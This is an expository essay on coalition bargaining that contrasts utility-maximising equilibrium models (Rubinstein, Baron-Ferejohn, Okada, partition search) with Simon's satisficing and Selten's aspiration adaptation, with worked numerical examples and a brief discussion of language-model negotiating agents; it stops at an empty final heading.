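# Bounded rationality and aspiration-based cooperation among AI agents in bargaining and coalition formation

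## Coalition bargaining, maximising and satisficing

Coalition bargaining is negotiation over who will work with whom and how the partners will divide what they earn. Political parties do it when none of them holds a majority, and firms do it when they bid jointly for a contract. Economists have mostly studied it with a model in which every participant works out its best course of action and foresees what the others will do. A second line of work began with Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which proposed a simpler decision-maker that has a target, accepts any option that meets it, and raises or lowers the target with experience.

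### Fallbacks, coalitions and the core

In the smallest case, two agents can earn 100 together, say, while agent 1 can earn 20 alone and agent 2 can earn 10. These lone earnings are their fallbacks, which they get if they make no deal. A self-interested agent refuses anything worse than its fallback, so the two bargain over the remaining 70. The possible agreements and the fallbacks make up a bargaining problem. Splitting the 70 equally gives 55 to agent 1 and 45 to agent 2, but a division of 85 and 15 would also leave both better off than no deal.

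With a third agent, an agent that dislikes its share can leave with one partner and shut the other out. A coalition is a group of agents that agree to act together and divide what they earn. The characteristic function, v(S), gives the total value that a coalition S can earn by itself. For instance, v(12) is what agents 1 and 2 can earn without agent 3. Two small games show much of what can happen.

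| Coalition | Majority game | Unequal game |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent alone | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 100 | 60 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 100 | 80 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The majority game resembles a parliament of three equal parties in which any two can govern and adding the third brings no further gain. In the unequal game, agent 3 is the most valuable partner and agent 1 the least.

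The core is the set of divisions of the whole group's value that no smaller coalition can improve on for all its members. In the majority game the core is empty, because some pair of agents can always do better by making a new deal. Suppose agents 1 and 2 get 50 each and agent 3 gets nothing. Agent 3 can offer agent 2 a share of 60 and keep 40. Agent 1, now left out, can offer agent 3 a share of 50 and keep 50, which gives agent 2 a reason to make another offer. A pair can also improve on equal thirds, since any two agents would hold about 67 between them and could have 100.

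A short calculation shows why. Call the three shares x₁, x₂ and x₃. To keep every pair from leaving, the shares must satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ v(12), x₁ + x₃ ≥ v(13), x₂ + x₃ ≥ v(23).

Add the three inequalities. Each share appears twice on the left, and the shares sum to v(123), so a core division can exist only if

v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(123).

Dehez and Pacini (2024) point out in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* that for three agents this inequality is also sufficient for a non-empty core when the game is superadditive, which means that separate coalitions never lose value by merging. Both games are superadditive, but the pair values sum to 300 in the majority game and 240 in the unequal game. Both sums exceed the limit of 200, so both cores are empty.

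In the unequal game, agents 2 and 3 can earn 100 without agent 1, so they will leave unless agent 1 takes nothing. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can take at most 20 and agent 3 at most 40. These limits add up to 60, so no division of the group's 100 satisfies all three pairs. If v(123) rises to 130 and the pairs' values stay the same, the limits become 30, 50 and 70, which add up to more than 130. The division (25, 45, 60) is then in the core. Agents 1 and 2 receive 70 against the 60 they could earn alone, agents 1 and 3 receive 85 against 80, and agents 2 and 3 receive 105 against 100. The core first appears when v(123) reaches 120, where it contains only the division (20, 40, 60). Agents can still demand 20, 40 and 60 when the whole group has only 100, because each pair can earn exactly what its two members demand. Such a list of demands is an example of an aspiration vector.

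Empty cores are not rare. Dehez and Pacini scale every three-agent game so that a lone agent earns 0 and the whole group earns 1, and treat all pair values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their figures imply that one in six of these games has an empty core. Even when the core is not empty, it does not settle which division is fair. The Shapley value, a well-known rule for dividing gains, pays each agent the average of what it adds to the group over all the orders in which the agents could join. In the unequal game with v(123) at 130, it gives the agents roughly 33, 43 and 53. This division is outside the core, because agents 2 and 3 together get just under 97 and could earn 100 by leaving. Dehez and Pacini calculate that the Shapley value lies in the core in 64 percent of the superadditive three-agent games with a non-empty core.

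Agents can still reach a deal when the core is empty. In the majority game, two of them probably will, since otherwise everyone gets zero. But an observer cannot predict from stability alone which two will agree or on what terms, because that depends on whom the agents approach, what they accept and when they stop looking.

### The maximiser and the satisficer

The standard picture of a rational agent is the maximiser. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) describes the ideal as a complete and consistent preference order combined with a probability measure. The maximiser has a utility function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, and beliefs, which assign a probability p to every outcome that might follow from an action. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, the sum of p × u over the outcomes. Suppose agent 1 in the majority game cares only about its own earnings and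 has one chance to make an offer. It believes that agent 2 would accept a demand for 50 with probability 0.8 and a demand for 70 with probability 0.5. Demanding 50 is worth 40 on average and demanding 70 is worth 35, so it asks for 50.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry gives the classical argument for maximising expected utility, which rests on three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, if it ranks three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse its ranking of them. An agent that meets all three conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever process produces its choices.

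The hard part of bargaining is determining the 0.8 and the 0.5. Agent 2's reply depends on what it expects from agent 3, whose plans depend in turn on agents 1 and 2. Game theorists resolve this circularity by solving for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is the best response to the others'. The solution for the majority game depends on who may propose and how much agents lose from delay.

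Simon objected that maximising requires too much knowledge and computation. A maximiser must know every possible outcome, attach a definite payoff to each and rank them all, and it usually needs probabilities as well. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, Simon roughly estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, Simon could cut the number of lines to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100.

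Simon's alternative requires an aspiration level, a rule for searching through the options, and a rule for adjusting the aspiration level when search goes well or badly. The aspiration level is the payoff that an agent currently aims for and treats as good enough. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe an agent that sets a level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the agent changes the level by some amount and searches again. Simon described the idea in 1955 but first called it satisficing the following year, in an article on how an organism with very limited powers of thought could still feed itself.

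Simon illustrated the procedure with a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. He answered the obvious objection, that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, by agreeing that this is true when both offers are available together. But offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

Simon showed how a maximiser can also handle offers in sequence. On each day, the best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so the seller should accept anything above $15,000 the day before. On that day, there is a half chance of an acceptable offer, averaging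 $17,500, and a half chance that the seller will wait and get $15,000 on average. The best acceptance price two days before the end is therefore $16,250. The calculation is simple but requires knowing the whole distribution of future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without that knowledge will start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers received until one meets it.

An agent that uses a threshold is not necessarily a satisficer, because some optimal strategies are also just thresholds, as Artinger and colleagues note. In the problem of picking the best candidate from a sequence, with no going back, the optimal rule is to let the first 37 percent pass and then take the first candidate who beats them all. A maximiser differs from a satisficer in calculating its threshold from known odds rather than setting it by a rough rule based on experience. Artinger and colleagues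 argue that calculation is the standard when the options, outcomes and odds are known, but that simple rules can do better when they are not known or the problem is too large to solve. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon took a more balanced view. He said that a decision-maker can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Bargaining with strangers whose habits are unknown seems closer to the case where the odds are unknown, though a game as small as the majority game, with fixed rules, may be simple enough to calculate.

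Much depends on the rule for adjusting the aspiration level. Simon's version was vague. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If the level can fall far enough, the agent will eventually find something acceptable. Simon also allowed for a more persistent agent, which keeps its level and widens its search instead. In a coalition game, an agent that has failed to get 60 from one partner can settle for 50 or demand 60 from another partner, and these choices have different consequences.

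Evidence from the used-car trade suggests that the distinction between the models matters for prediction. Artinger and colleagues report a study of online prices in which a standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market well, but did not capture how individual dealers changed their prices. Nearly all of them started high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sold, as a satisficing rule predicts. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could therefore have different prices because one had been there longer. The equilibrium model is enough to predict the average price, but a buyer who wants to predict what a particular dealer will do next week needs to know the dealer's pricing procedure.

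### Three things called bounded rationality

Simon used "bounded rationality" to mean choice within the limits of an agent's information and computing power. Writers have since used the phrase for at least three different ideas, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

In one approach, known as costly computation, the agent still maximises but counts its own time and effort against the payoff. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, saw the need for something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Economists often treat bounded rationality as this kind of maximising under constraints. Simon objected that an agent does not generally know how much effort further search would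 take or what it would yield, and that deciding how long to think itself takes thought.

In noisy choice, the agent compares its options and tends to pick the better one, but it makes mistakes, and it makes fewer of them as the difference between the options grows. In satisficing, the third idea, the agent stops at the first option that meets its aspiration level, so it can settle for less than the best without making a mistake. The game theorist Reinhard Selten used "bounded rationality" only for non-optimising procedures built on search, satisficing and the adaptation of aspirations.

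The differences appear in a single decision in the majority game, when agent 1 has an offer of 40 from agent 2 and has not yet spoken to agent 3.

- An agent with costly computation estimates that asking agent 3 has a 30 percent chance of gaining it another 10, which is worth 3. If asking costs 5 in time and effort, it takes the 40.
- A noisy agent thinks that refusing is worth 30 on average, so accepting is better by 10. In a common formula its probability of accepting is 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is that advantage and λ measures how precise the agent is. With λ at 0.1, it accepts 73 percent of the time.
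- A satisficer with an aspiration level of 45 refuses. With a level of 35 it would have accepted without wondering about agent 3 at all.

When the offer rises to 44, the noisy agent's acceptance rate rises to 80 percent, while the satisficer aiming for 45 still refuses. At 45 the satisficer accepts every time. An observer who sees enough offers and replies can therefore tell the two apart, because the noisy agent's acceptance rate rises gradually and the satisficer's jumps at its aspiration level. This is harder if the satisficer's level changes between offers.

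### Why the model matters for negotiating agents

Firms have begun to use software to negotiate, including language-model agents, which are large language models that make offers, reply and vote on behalf of a person or firm. When two such agents meet, each one's success depends on correctly predicting how the other will bargain. If agent 1 calculates that a maximising partner would accept 35 in the majority game, it will offer 35. But if agent 2 is holding out for 50, it will reject the offer and may make a deal with agent 3 instead. A negotiator can only guess how a human partner thinks, but a designer can program a software agent with an aspiration level, a search rule and an adjustment rule, or have it calculate an equilibrium. Simon hoped in 1955 that definitions of limited rationality might guide the design of computing equipment as well as describe human choice. A language model without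 such instructions is not built to follow either approach, so experiments are needed to find out how it bargains.

An agent's way of choosing serves its owner and the other parties if others can predict the agent and if groups of such agents reach good deals. Predicting an agent may take more than knowing what it wants. In a 1959 passage that Artinger and colleagues quote, Simon held that to predict behaviour in a complex and changing environment "it is not enough to know its goals"; one must also know how the decision-maker adapts. A good deal leaves nobody below their fallback, is reached without wasteful delay and captures most of the available value. In the unequal game, a deal between agents 1 and 2 alone falls short because it earns 60 when 100 was available. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, three agents that each demand 60 in the majority game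 and never give way are perfectly predictable, but they all get nothing because no pair can split 100 so that both members receive 60.

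## How utility-maximising agents bargain, and what the calculation costs

A maximiser in the majority game has to know which offers the others will accept. Once the rules of the negotiation are fixed, an equilibrium specifies these offers. Finding an equilibrium for two agents only requires solving a pair of equations. With more agents, each proposer also has to decide whom to include, and someone has to calculate every coalition's value.

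### Patience as bargaining power

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, and they continue until they agree. Neither gets anything without a deal, and a deal is worth less the later it comes. In the most common version, each player has a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. If d is 0.9, a share of 50 in the next round is worth 45 now.

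Many outcomes are possible if agents believe empty threats. Agent 1 could demand 99 of 100 and threaten to refuse everything else forever, but if agent 2 refused and made a reasonable counter-offer, agent 1 would do better to accept it. Rubinstein therefore required the strategies to be best responses from every point in the negotiation onwards, including points that the agents never reach. Game theorists call this subgame perfection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that it is the same requirement as Bellman's principle of optimality in reinforcement learning. Simon's house seller also follows it when working back from the last day to find the best acceptance price.

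Let x₁ be what agent 1 keeps of 100 when it proposes, and x₂ what agent 2 keeps when it proposes. If agent 2 refuses, it will get x₂ one round later, which is worth d₂x₂ now. Agent 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more. The same holds with the roles reversed, so

x₁ = 100 − d₂x₂ and x₂ = 100 − d₁x₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x₁ = 100(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

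If both discount factors are 0.9, agent 1 keeps about 53 and agent 2 accepts 47 at once. If agent 2's factor falls to 0.8, agent 1 keeps 71. Agent 2 accepts the remaining 29 because it would lose more by waiting than it could gain. Moving first matters less when rounds are short. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, agent 1 gets 67 if it proposes first and 66 if it doesn't. Agent 1 still gets the larger share because it is more patient, losing half as much as agent 2 in each round.

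Rubinstein also considered agents that lose a fixed amount for each round of delay instead of a percentage. A small difference in these losses then gives one agent all or nearly all of the 100, whereas percentage losses gave only a moderate advantage. If agent 1 loses 1 per round and agent 2 loses 2, agent 1 gets the whole 100. If the losses are swapped, agent 1 gets only 1, even though it still moves first.

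### Buying votes

David Baron and John Ferejohn extended the approach to committees in 1989. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory studies, sets out their model. A committee of n agents divides a budget of 1, and a proposal needs q votes to pass, including the proposer's own. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If it passes, the game ends. If it fails, every share is discounted by the factor d and a new round begins.

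The solution follows from what an agent can expect if a proposal fails. All the agents are in the same position before the next proposer is known, and they will divide the whole budget in that round, so each expects 1/n on average. After one round of delay, that is worth d/n. An agent therefore votes for any proposal that gives it at least d/n and against anything less. The proposer buys the q − 1 votes it needs at d/n each, gives the other agents nothing and keeps

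1 − (q − 1)d/n.

In the majority game, n is 3, q is 2 and the budget is 100. If d is 0.9, each agent expects a third of 100 from the next round, which is worth 30 now. The proposer offers 30 to one partner, chosen at random, and keeps 70. The third agent gets nothing. Each agent is equally likely to end up with 70, 30 or 0, so it gets 33⅓ on average, which matches the third of 100 it expected.

Agent 1 earlier had to guess how likely agent 2 was to accept a demand for 50 or 70. In the equilibrium, agent 2 is certain to accept either demand, and it refuses any demand above 70.

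The proposer keeps a large advantage no matter how patient the agents are. As d approaches 1, the division approaches 67 and 33, whereas two equally patient agents in Rubinstein's model would approach 50 each. A responder accepts less in the majority game because an agent that refuses 30 may be left out of the next deal, whereas a responder in Rubinstein's game knows that it will make the next offer.

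The core of the majority game is empty, but the model still gives a definite answer. The excluded agent would accept 20 or offer the partner 50, but it can't do either because the game ends once two agents have voted in favour. The answer therefore depends on the rules of the negotiation as well as the coalition values. It also depends on an assumption about memory.

### What "stationary" assumes

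The 70/30/0 division is the outcome of a stationary equilibrium. An agent's strategy is stationary if its actions in a round do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The agent can respond to the current proposal, but it cannot reward or punish anyone for an earlier one.

Without this restriction, the model predicts very little. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that any division can be an equilibrium if the committee is large enough and its members are patient enough. Suppose five agents with d at 0.95 decide by majority and expect to split 100 equally. One proposer tries to keep 40 and offers 30 each to two partners. With stationary strategies, both would accept, since refusing is worth only 19. But suppose everyone expects the next deal to punish the proposer by dividing the 100 equally among the two agents it left out and one of its two partners. That partner expects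 33 in the next round, which is worth almost 32 today, so it votes against. The proposal then fails with two votes out of five, so no proposer departs from the equal split. A similar threat could sustain a very unequal division.

Defenders of the restriction argue that the stationary equilibrium is the simplest and therefore the most likely. This is plausible for strangers who meet once under fixed rules, but less so for agents that keep records. The restriction also excludes the behaviour that Simon put at the centre of his theory, because an agent that lowers its demand after a refusal is not stationary.

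Some negotiation rules also require agents to remember earlier rounds. Cipolina-Kun (2023), in *Markovian Embeddings for Coalitional Bargaining Games*, considers a rule that forbids agents to repeat a rejected proposal, which should speed up agreement. The options in each round then depend on every proposal rejected so far, not only on the current proposer and proposal. Cipolina-Kun therefore treats the record of proposals and replies as part of the current situation. This allows the usual methods to be applied again, but each agent has to consider many more situations.

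### When the whole group fails to form

Coalitions in the majority game all earn 100. Akira Okada extended the random-proposer model to games in which different coalitions can earn different amounts. The proposer chooses a coalition to join and proposes how to divide its value, and the coalition forms if every other member accepts. In the three-agent version, the game then ends.

A proposer includes another agent only if that agent brings in at least as much as it costs. Suppose all three agents expect the whole group to form. Each then expects a third of v(123), so its price is d × v(123)/3. Leaving out agent 3 saves that amount but loses v(123) − v(12). The whole group is therefore certain to form only if

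v(123) − v(12) ≥ d × v(123)/3,

and likewise for the other two pairs. For very patient agents, this means that no pair can be worth more than two thirds of what the whole group earns, or in other words that no pair earns more per head than the group does.

*The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) gives an example in which every pair can earn 90 and all three agents can earn 100. With d close to 1, the proposer offers 30 to one partner, keeps 60 and leaves the third agent with nothing. All three would be better off with 64, 32 and 4. But the third agent would refuse 4 because it expects 30 from the next round, and the proposer won't offer it 30 when including it adds only 10 to the total. The agents therefore waste a tenth of the available value, even though they have complete information and can negotiate freely.

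Okada shows that renegotiation can recover the loss. If the first deal stands as a fallback while the agents look for a better one, they eventually reach the full 100. However, this gives the first proposer a reason to form a pair before approaching the third agent. In the example, if the agents are very patient, two of them would first agree on 60 and 30, and all three would then share the extra 10 about equally, for final payoffs of roughly 63, 33 and 3. The third agent gets so little because it bargains only over what is left after the other two have secured their shares.

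*The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) classifies the stationary equilibria of three-agent games by working through all 343 patterns of coalitions that the agents might propose. When agents are very patient and have equal chances to propose, the whole group forms almost every time if the core is not empty. If the core is empty, some value is lost on average.

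In the unequal game, when the whole group is worth 130, the model gives a single division from the core, which is 30, 50 and 50. Agent 1 gets exactly the 30 it adds to the other two agents' 100, which they split equally. When the whole group is worth only 100, the core is empty, and the same kind of equations give expected payoffs of about 10, 30 and 50. Agents 2 and 3 nearly always choose each other, and whichever of them proposes keeps about 20 more than it would have accepted as a responder. When agent 1 proposes, it forms a pair worth 60 or 80 and keeps about 30. These smaller deals bring the average total down to about 90.

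These payoffs are close to the aspiration vector (20, 40, 60). Each agent keeps about 10 more than its aspiration when it proposes and accepts about 10 less when another agent proposes.

Agents may also differ in how patient they are and how often they get to propose. Okada (2011) allows for both in *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers* and finds that an efficient equilibrium still gives a division in the core. Okada also applies the model to an employer bargaining with several workers. Some workers can be involuntarily unemployed, but this unemployment disappears as the agents become very patient.

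### What the agents have to know

These solutions require each agent to know the others' payoffs and patience, to know that the others know its own, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The agents also need common knowledge that they all maximise utility.

Mistakes about patience can delay agreement and waste value. Suppose two agents both have discount factors of 0.9, but agent 1 believes that agent 2's is 0.8. Agent 1 offers 29 out of 100. Agent 2 refuses because it expects to keep 53 by making the next proposal, and then offers agent 1 the remaining 47. Agent 1 refuses because it expects to get 71 a round later. Each agent calculates correctly from its own beliefs, but they lose a tenth of the remaining value every round until one of them revises its beliefs.

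Beliefs about the others' reasoning matter just as much. In the majority game, agent 2 accepts 30 because it expects future proposers to be as tough as the present one. Suppose it instead believes that the others usually split equally. It would then expect to get 50 whenever one of them picked it as a partner, and to keep 70 when it was the proposer. That makes the next round worth 40 on average, or 36 now, so it refuses the 30. To predict this refusal, a proposer has to know what agent 2 believes about the other agents.

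The coalition values themselves may be unknown. Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, study haulage firms that save money by sharing deliveries. Finding a coalition's value requires planning the best routes for all its members' deliveries together. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Three firms can form four coalitions of two or more members, six can form 57, and ten can form 1,013. According to earlier work that Mak and colleagues cite, methods that need every coalition value are practical only up to about six firms.

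Their three-firm example also shows that a shortcut can mislead. The three firms gain 0.88 by working together, firms 1 and 2 gain 0.76 as a pair, and the other pairs gain 0.24 and 0.01. Since firms 1 and 2 earn 0.38 each as a pair and the trio earns only 0.29 per firm, Mak and colleagues conclude that firms 1 and 2 should leave firm 3 out. That is right if the trio must split its gain equally. But the core of this game is not empty, so if the firms can divide the gain as they like and are very patient, Okada's results imply that the trio will almost always form. Firm 3 would get the 0.12 it adds, and the other two would get 0.38 each.

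Mak and colleagues train agents with reinforcement learning so that they don't have to compute the coalition values. The agents see the delivery locations and the state of the bargaining, and learn by trial and error whom to approach and what to accept. Their agreements correlated well with the Shapley value, and the method cut running time by 88 percent. But the experiments involved only three firms, so they don't show whether the method works for the larger groups where it would be most useful.

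### Searching through the partitions

Agents often divide into several coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. Such a division is called a partition. If merging coalitions never loses value, the best partition puts all the agents together. But merging can lose value when a larger group is hard to coordinate, breaks competition law or faces a harder joint planning problem, and someone then has to search for the best partition.

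The number of partitions can be built up one agent at a time. A new agent either joins one of the existing coalitions or starts its own. If S(a, i) is the number of ways to divide a agents into i coalitions, then

S(a, i) = i × S(a − 1, i) + S(a − 1, i − 1).

Adding S(a, i) over all i gives the total number of partitions. Three agents have 5 partitions and four have 15, and the number grows very fast after that.

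| Agents | Possible coalitions | Possible partitions | Partitions to search for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion | 524,288 |

The last column comes from *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998), which gives a way to find a partition whose value is guaranteed to be within a known fraction of the best, without checking every partition. The method checks the whole group and then every way of splitting it in two. With *a* agents, this takes 2^(*a*−1) partitions, and every possible coalition appears in at least one of them. The best partition overall contains at most *a* coalitions, none worth more than the most valuable coalition found. If no coalition has a negative value, the best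 partition found is therefore worth at least 1/*a* of the best overall.

A smaller search can't guarantee anything, because it would leave out at least one coalition, which might be worth more than all the others together. But checking one more partition, the one in which every agent is alone, doubles the guarantee. For ten agents, the first 512 partitions guarantee a tenth of the best possible value, and the 513th raises this to a fifth. After that, the guarantee improves much more slowly.

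A fifth of the best value is a weak guarantee, though it describes the worst case and a typical search may do far better. Examining only 512 of 115,975 partitions greatly reduces the search, but the required number still doubles with each additional agent. The guarantee also covers only the total value, so an agent might still object to its share by pointing to a partition that no other agent has examined. Sandholm and colleagues suggest that the negotiation rules should forbid such objections.

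When self-interested agents share the work of searching, one may hide a partition that is good for the group but bad for itself. Sandholm and colleagues propose random checks, in which one agent repeats part of another's search and collects a penalty if it finds a better partition than the other reported. If the penalty is high enough, agents rarely cheat and very few checks are needed.

### When computation has a price

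Partition search takes the value of each coalition as given. Sandholm and Lesser made the value depend on computation in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents* (1995), and extended the theory in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997). Their agents have to solve a difficult planning problem, and computing time costs money. Each agent's algorithm has a performance profile, which describes how its solution improves with computing time. A coalition computes as long as the improvement is worth the cost, and its value is what remains after paying for the computation.

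Suppose two haulage firms could save 18 a day with a joint plan that takes one hour to compute, or 26 with a plan that takes three hours. If an hour of computing costs 2, they should choose the three-hour plan, for a net gain of 20. If it costs 5, they should choose the one-hour plan and gain 13. If it costs 20, both plans cost more to compute than they save, so the firms should work separately, even though their lorries and customers haven't changed. A faster algorithm could make a joint plan worthwhile again.

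Sandholm and Lesser tested the theory on vehicle routing with real data from five dispatch centres. There were few enough centres to consider all 52 partitions, but the routing problems were too large to solve exactly, so the value of each partition could only be estimated. They found that the algorithms' performance profiles and the price of computation strongly affected both which partition was best and whether it was stable. Two negotiators with the same customers and costs can therefore have good reasons to choose different partners if they use different software.

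The theory belongs to the costly-computation form of bounded rationality, so it faces Simon's objection that an agent has to know in advance how much another hour of computing will improve its plan. Agents that know this can choose a partition first and compute their plans afterwards. Without that knowledge, Sandholm and colleagues note, an agent may want to leave when its coalition's plan turns out worse than expected. The agents then have to negotiate and compute at the same time.

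### Agents that look one move ahead

Some agents can skip most of this calculation if the rules for dividing the gains are fixed in advance. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies agents that switch teams whenever doing so would immediately raise their own payoff, without considering how others might react. The process stops at a Nash-stable partition, in which no single agent would gain by moving.

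Augustine and colleagues compare three payment rules. The first pays each agent what its current team would lose if it left. The second pays each agent what it added when it joined. The third pays each agent its Shapley value within its team. Suppose team A earns 10 with one member and 14 with two, while team B earns 5 with one. If both agents are in team A, the first rule pays them 4 each, so one of them moves to team B for 5 and the total rises from 14 to 15. The second rule has the same effect, because the agent that joined later gets 4. Under the Shapley rule, both get 7 and stay in team A.

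All three rules lead to teams that earn at least half of the best possible total. For the first two, Augustine and colleagues also show that the agents approach this level quickly if the one with the most to gain always moves next. For example, ten agents need at most 12 moves to reach 45 percent of the best total from any starting point. If payment depends on the order of joining and everyone starts without a team, the agents can reach a stable state with one move each.

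The result holds when an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. This assumption is reasonable for workers with overlapping skills, but it fails in the majority game, where the first member of a coalition adds nothing and the second adds 100. Simple agents do well here partly because the designer has fixed the payment rule, so they don't have to bargain over shares as Baron and Ferejohn's agents do.

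### Predicting the effect of a rule

The usual defence of maximising models is that they can predict how outcomes change when the rules change, even if the predicted shares are wrong. Baron and Ferejohn's formula gives many such predictions. The table applies it to a budget of 100.

| Agents | Votes needed | Discount factor | Proposer keeps | Each paid partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 70 | 30 |
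| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 64 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 18 |

Moving from majority rule to unanimity should bring everyone into the deal and cut the proposer's share, while the share needed to win each vote stays the same. If agents lose more by waiting, proposers should be able to win votes with smaller offers. These predictions can hold even if agents care somewhat about fairness or make mistakes, as long as they still respond to what they would get by refusing. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that people in the laboratory mostly respond to the rules in the predicted direction, although proposers take less than the model predicts.

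A person can choose a voting rule for a group of negotiating agents knowing only the direction of change, but an agent making an offer in the majority game has to choose between figures such as 30 and 45.

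## How an agent sets and lowers its aspiration during a negotiation

An agent with an aspiration level can make an offer without working out what the others will accept, but the result depends on where the level starts, how far it moves each time and what makes it move. Simon had left these details vague. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten specified them in 1962 in their aspiration adaptation theory, published in German.

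### Several goals and no exchange rate

*Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996; published in a journal in 1998) gives a more formal account in English. It describes an agent that has several goals and never combines them into one utility. For example, a firm buying machine parts may want a low price and early delivery but not know how much a day's delay is worth.

In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus describe an agent that sets a separate aspiration level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. When there is room for improvement, the agent tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal first. When it can't reach all its levels at once, it retreats by lowering the level of a goal it has chosen. It adjusts only one goal's level at a time.

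Suppose the firm's buying agent wants to pay at most 90 and wait at most 10 days. Price is its more urgent goal, and delivery time is the goal it relaxes. It changes the price in steps of 5 and the delivery time in steps of 2 days. The seller can deliver in d days for any price of at least 120 − 2d, where d is between 5 and 20, but the buyer doesn't know this.

| Step | Highest price | Longest wait | Seller's lowest price for that wait | Possible? |
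|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 days | 100 | No |
| Retreat on delivery | 90 | 12 days | 96 | No |
| Retreat on delivery | 90 | 14 days | 92 | No |
| Retreat on delivery | 90 | 16 days | 88 | Yes |
| Try a better price | 85 | 16 days | 88 | No |

The buyer already knows that 90 in 14 days is impossible, so it settles for 90 in 16 days. If it had compromised on price instead, it would have moved to 95 and then 100, and bought at 100 with delivery in 10 days. The starting levels matter too. A less ambitious buyer that starts at 105 and 12 days gets the price down to 100, fails at 95, and then cuts the wait to 10 days. It ends up with the faster, more expensive deal, even though delivery is the goal it would compromise on.

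A maximiser would have to know how much each day of waiting costs the firm. If a day costs 1, the best deal is a price of 80 with delivery in 20 days. If a day costs 3, the best deal is a price of 110 with delivery in 5 days. The satisficing buyer doesn't need this figure, but it misses both deals.

The example also assumes that the seller is honest about what it can supply. In a real negotiation the buyer hears only refusals, which may be bluffs. A seller that always held out for 4 more than its lowest acceptable price would refuse 90 for supply in 16 days, and the buyer would fall back to 18 days.

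*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) tested the theory in a setting without an opponent. People ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, using a planning tool that showed whether any set of aspiration levels was achievable. They mostly changed their levels as the theory predicts, and those who kept the same goals tended to do better. But some people who had reached a stable position departed from the theory to look for a more profitable one.

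### Balancing two sets of aspirations

When both sides have aspirations, a theory also has to explain what agreement they reach. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a price negotiation as a series of concessions within a zone of possible agreement, which runs from the lowest price the seller would accept to the highest price the buyer would pay. If these limits are 60 and 100, splitting the range equally would give a price of 80.

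The economist Reinhard Tietz, who studied experimental wage negotiations, argued that bargainers balance their aspirations. Each side has several aspiration levels, such as the price it hopes for, a price it would be satisfied with and the worst price it would accept. The two sides settle where they have reached levels of the same rank. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) applies aspiration adaptation to Raiffa's zone and proposes a range of prices as the solution, rather than Raiffa's single point.

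| Level | Seller wants at least | Buyer wants to pay at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped for | 90 | 65 |
| Satisfactory | 70 | 76 |
| Worst acceptable | 60 | 100 |

With these levels, any price from 70 to 76 satisfies both sides, though neither gets the price it hoped for. The midpoint, 80, would satisfy the seller but be only acceptable to the buyer.

Tietz's idea also has an axiomatic version. Bargaining axioms usually state what conditions a fair or fully rational agreement must satisfy. Ahlert (2007), in *Aspiration Balancing Agreements*, bases the axioms on experimental findings about how people bargain, and argues that the resulting theory can also guide what people should agree to. One difficulty is that each side's levels are private, so a seller can gain by exaggerating. If it claims to need 75 to be satisfied when 70 would do, the range narrows to 75–76.

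### Aspirations as forecasts

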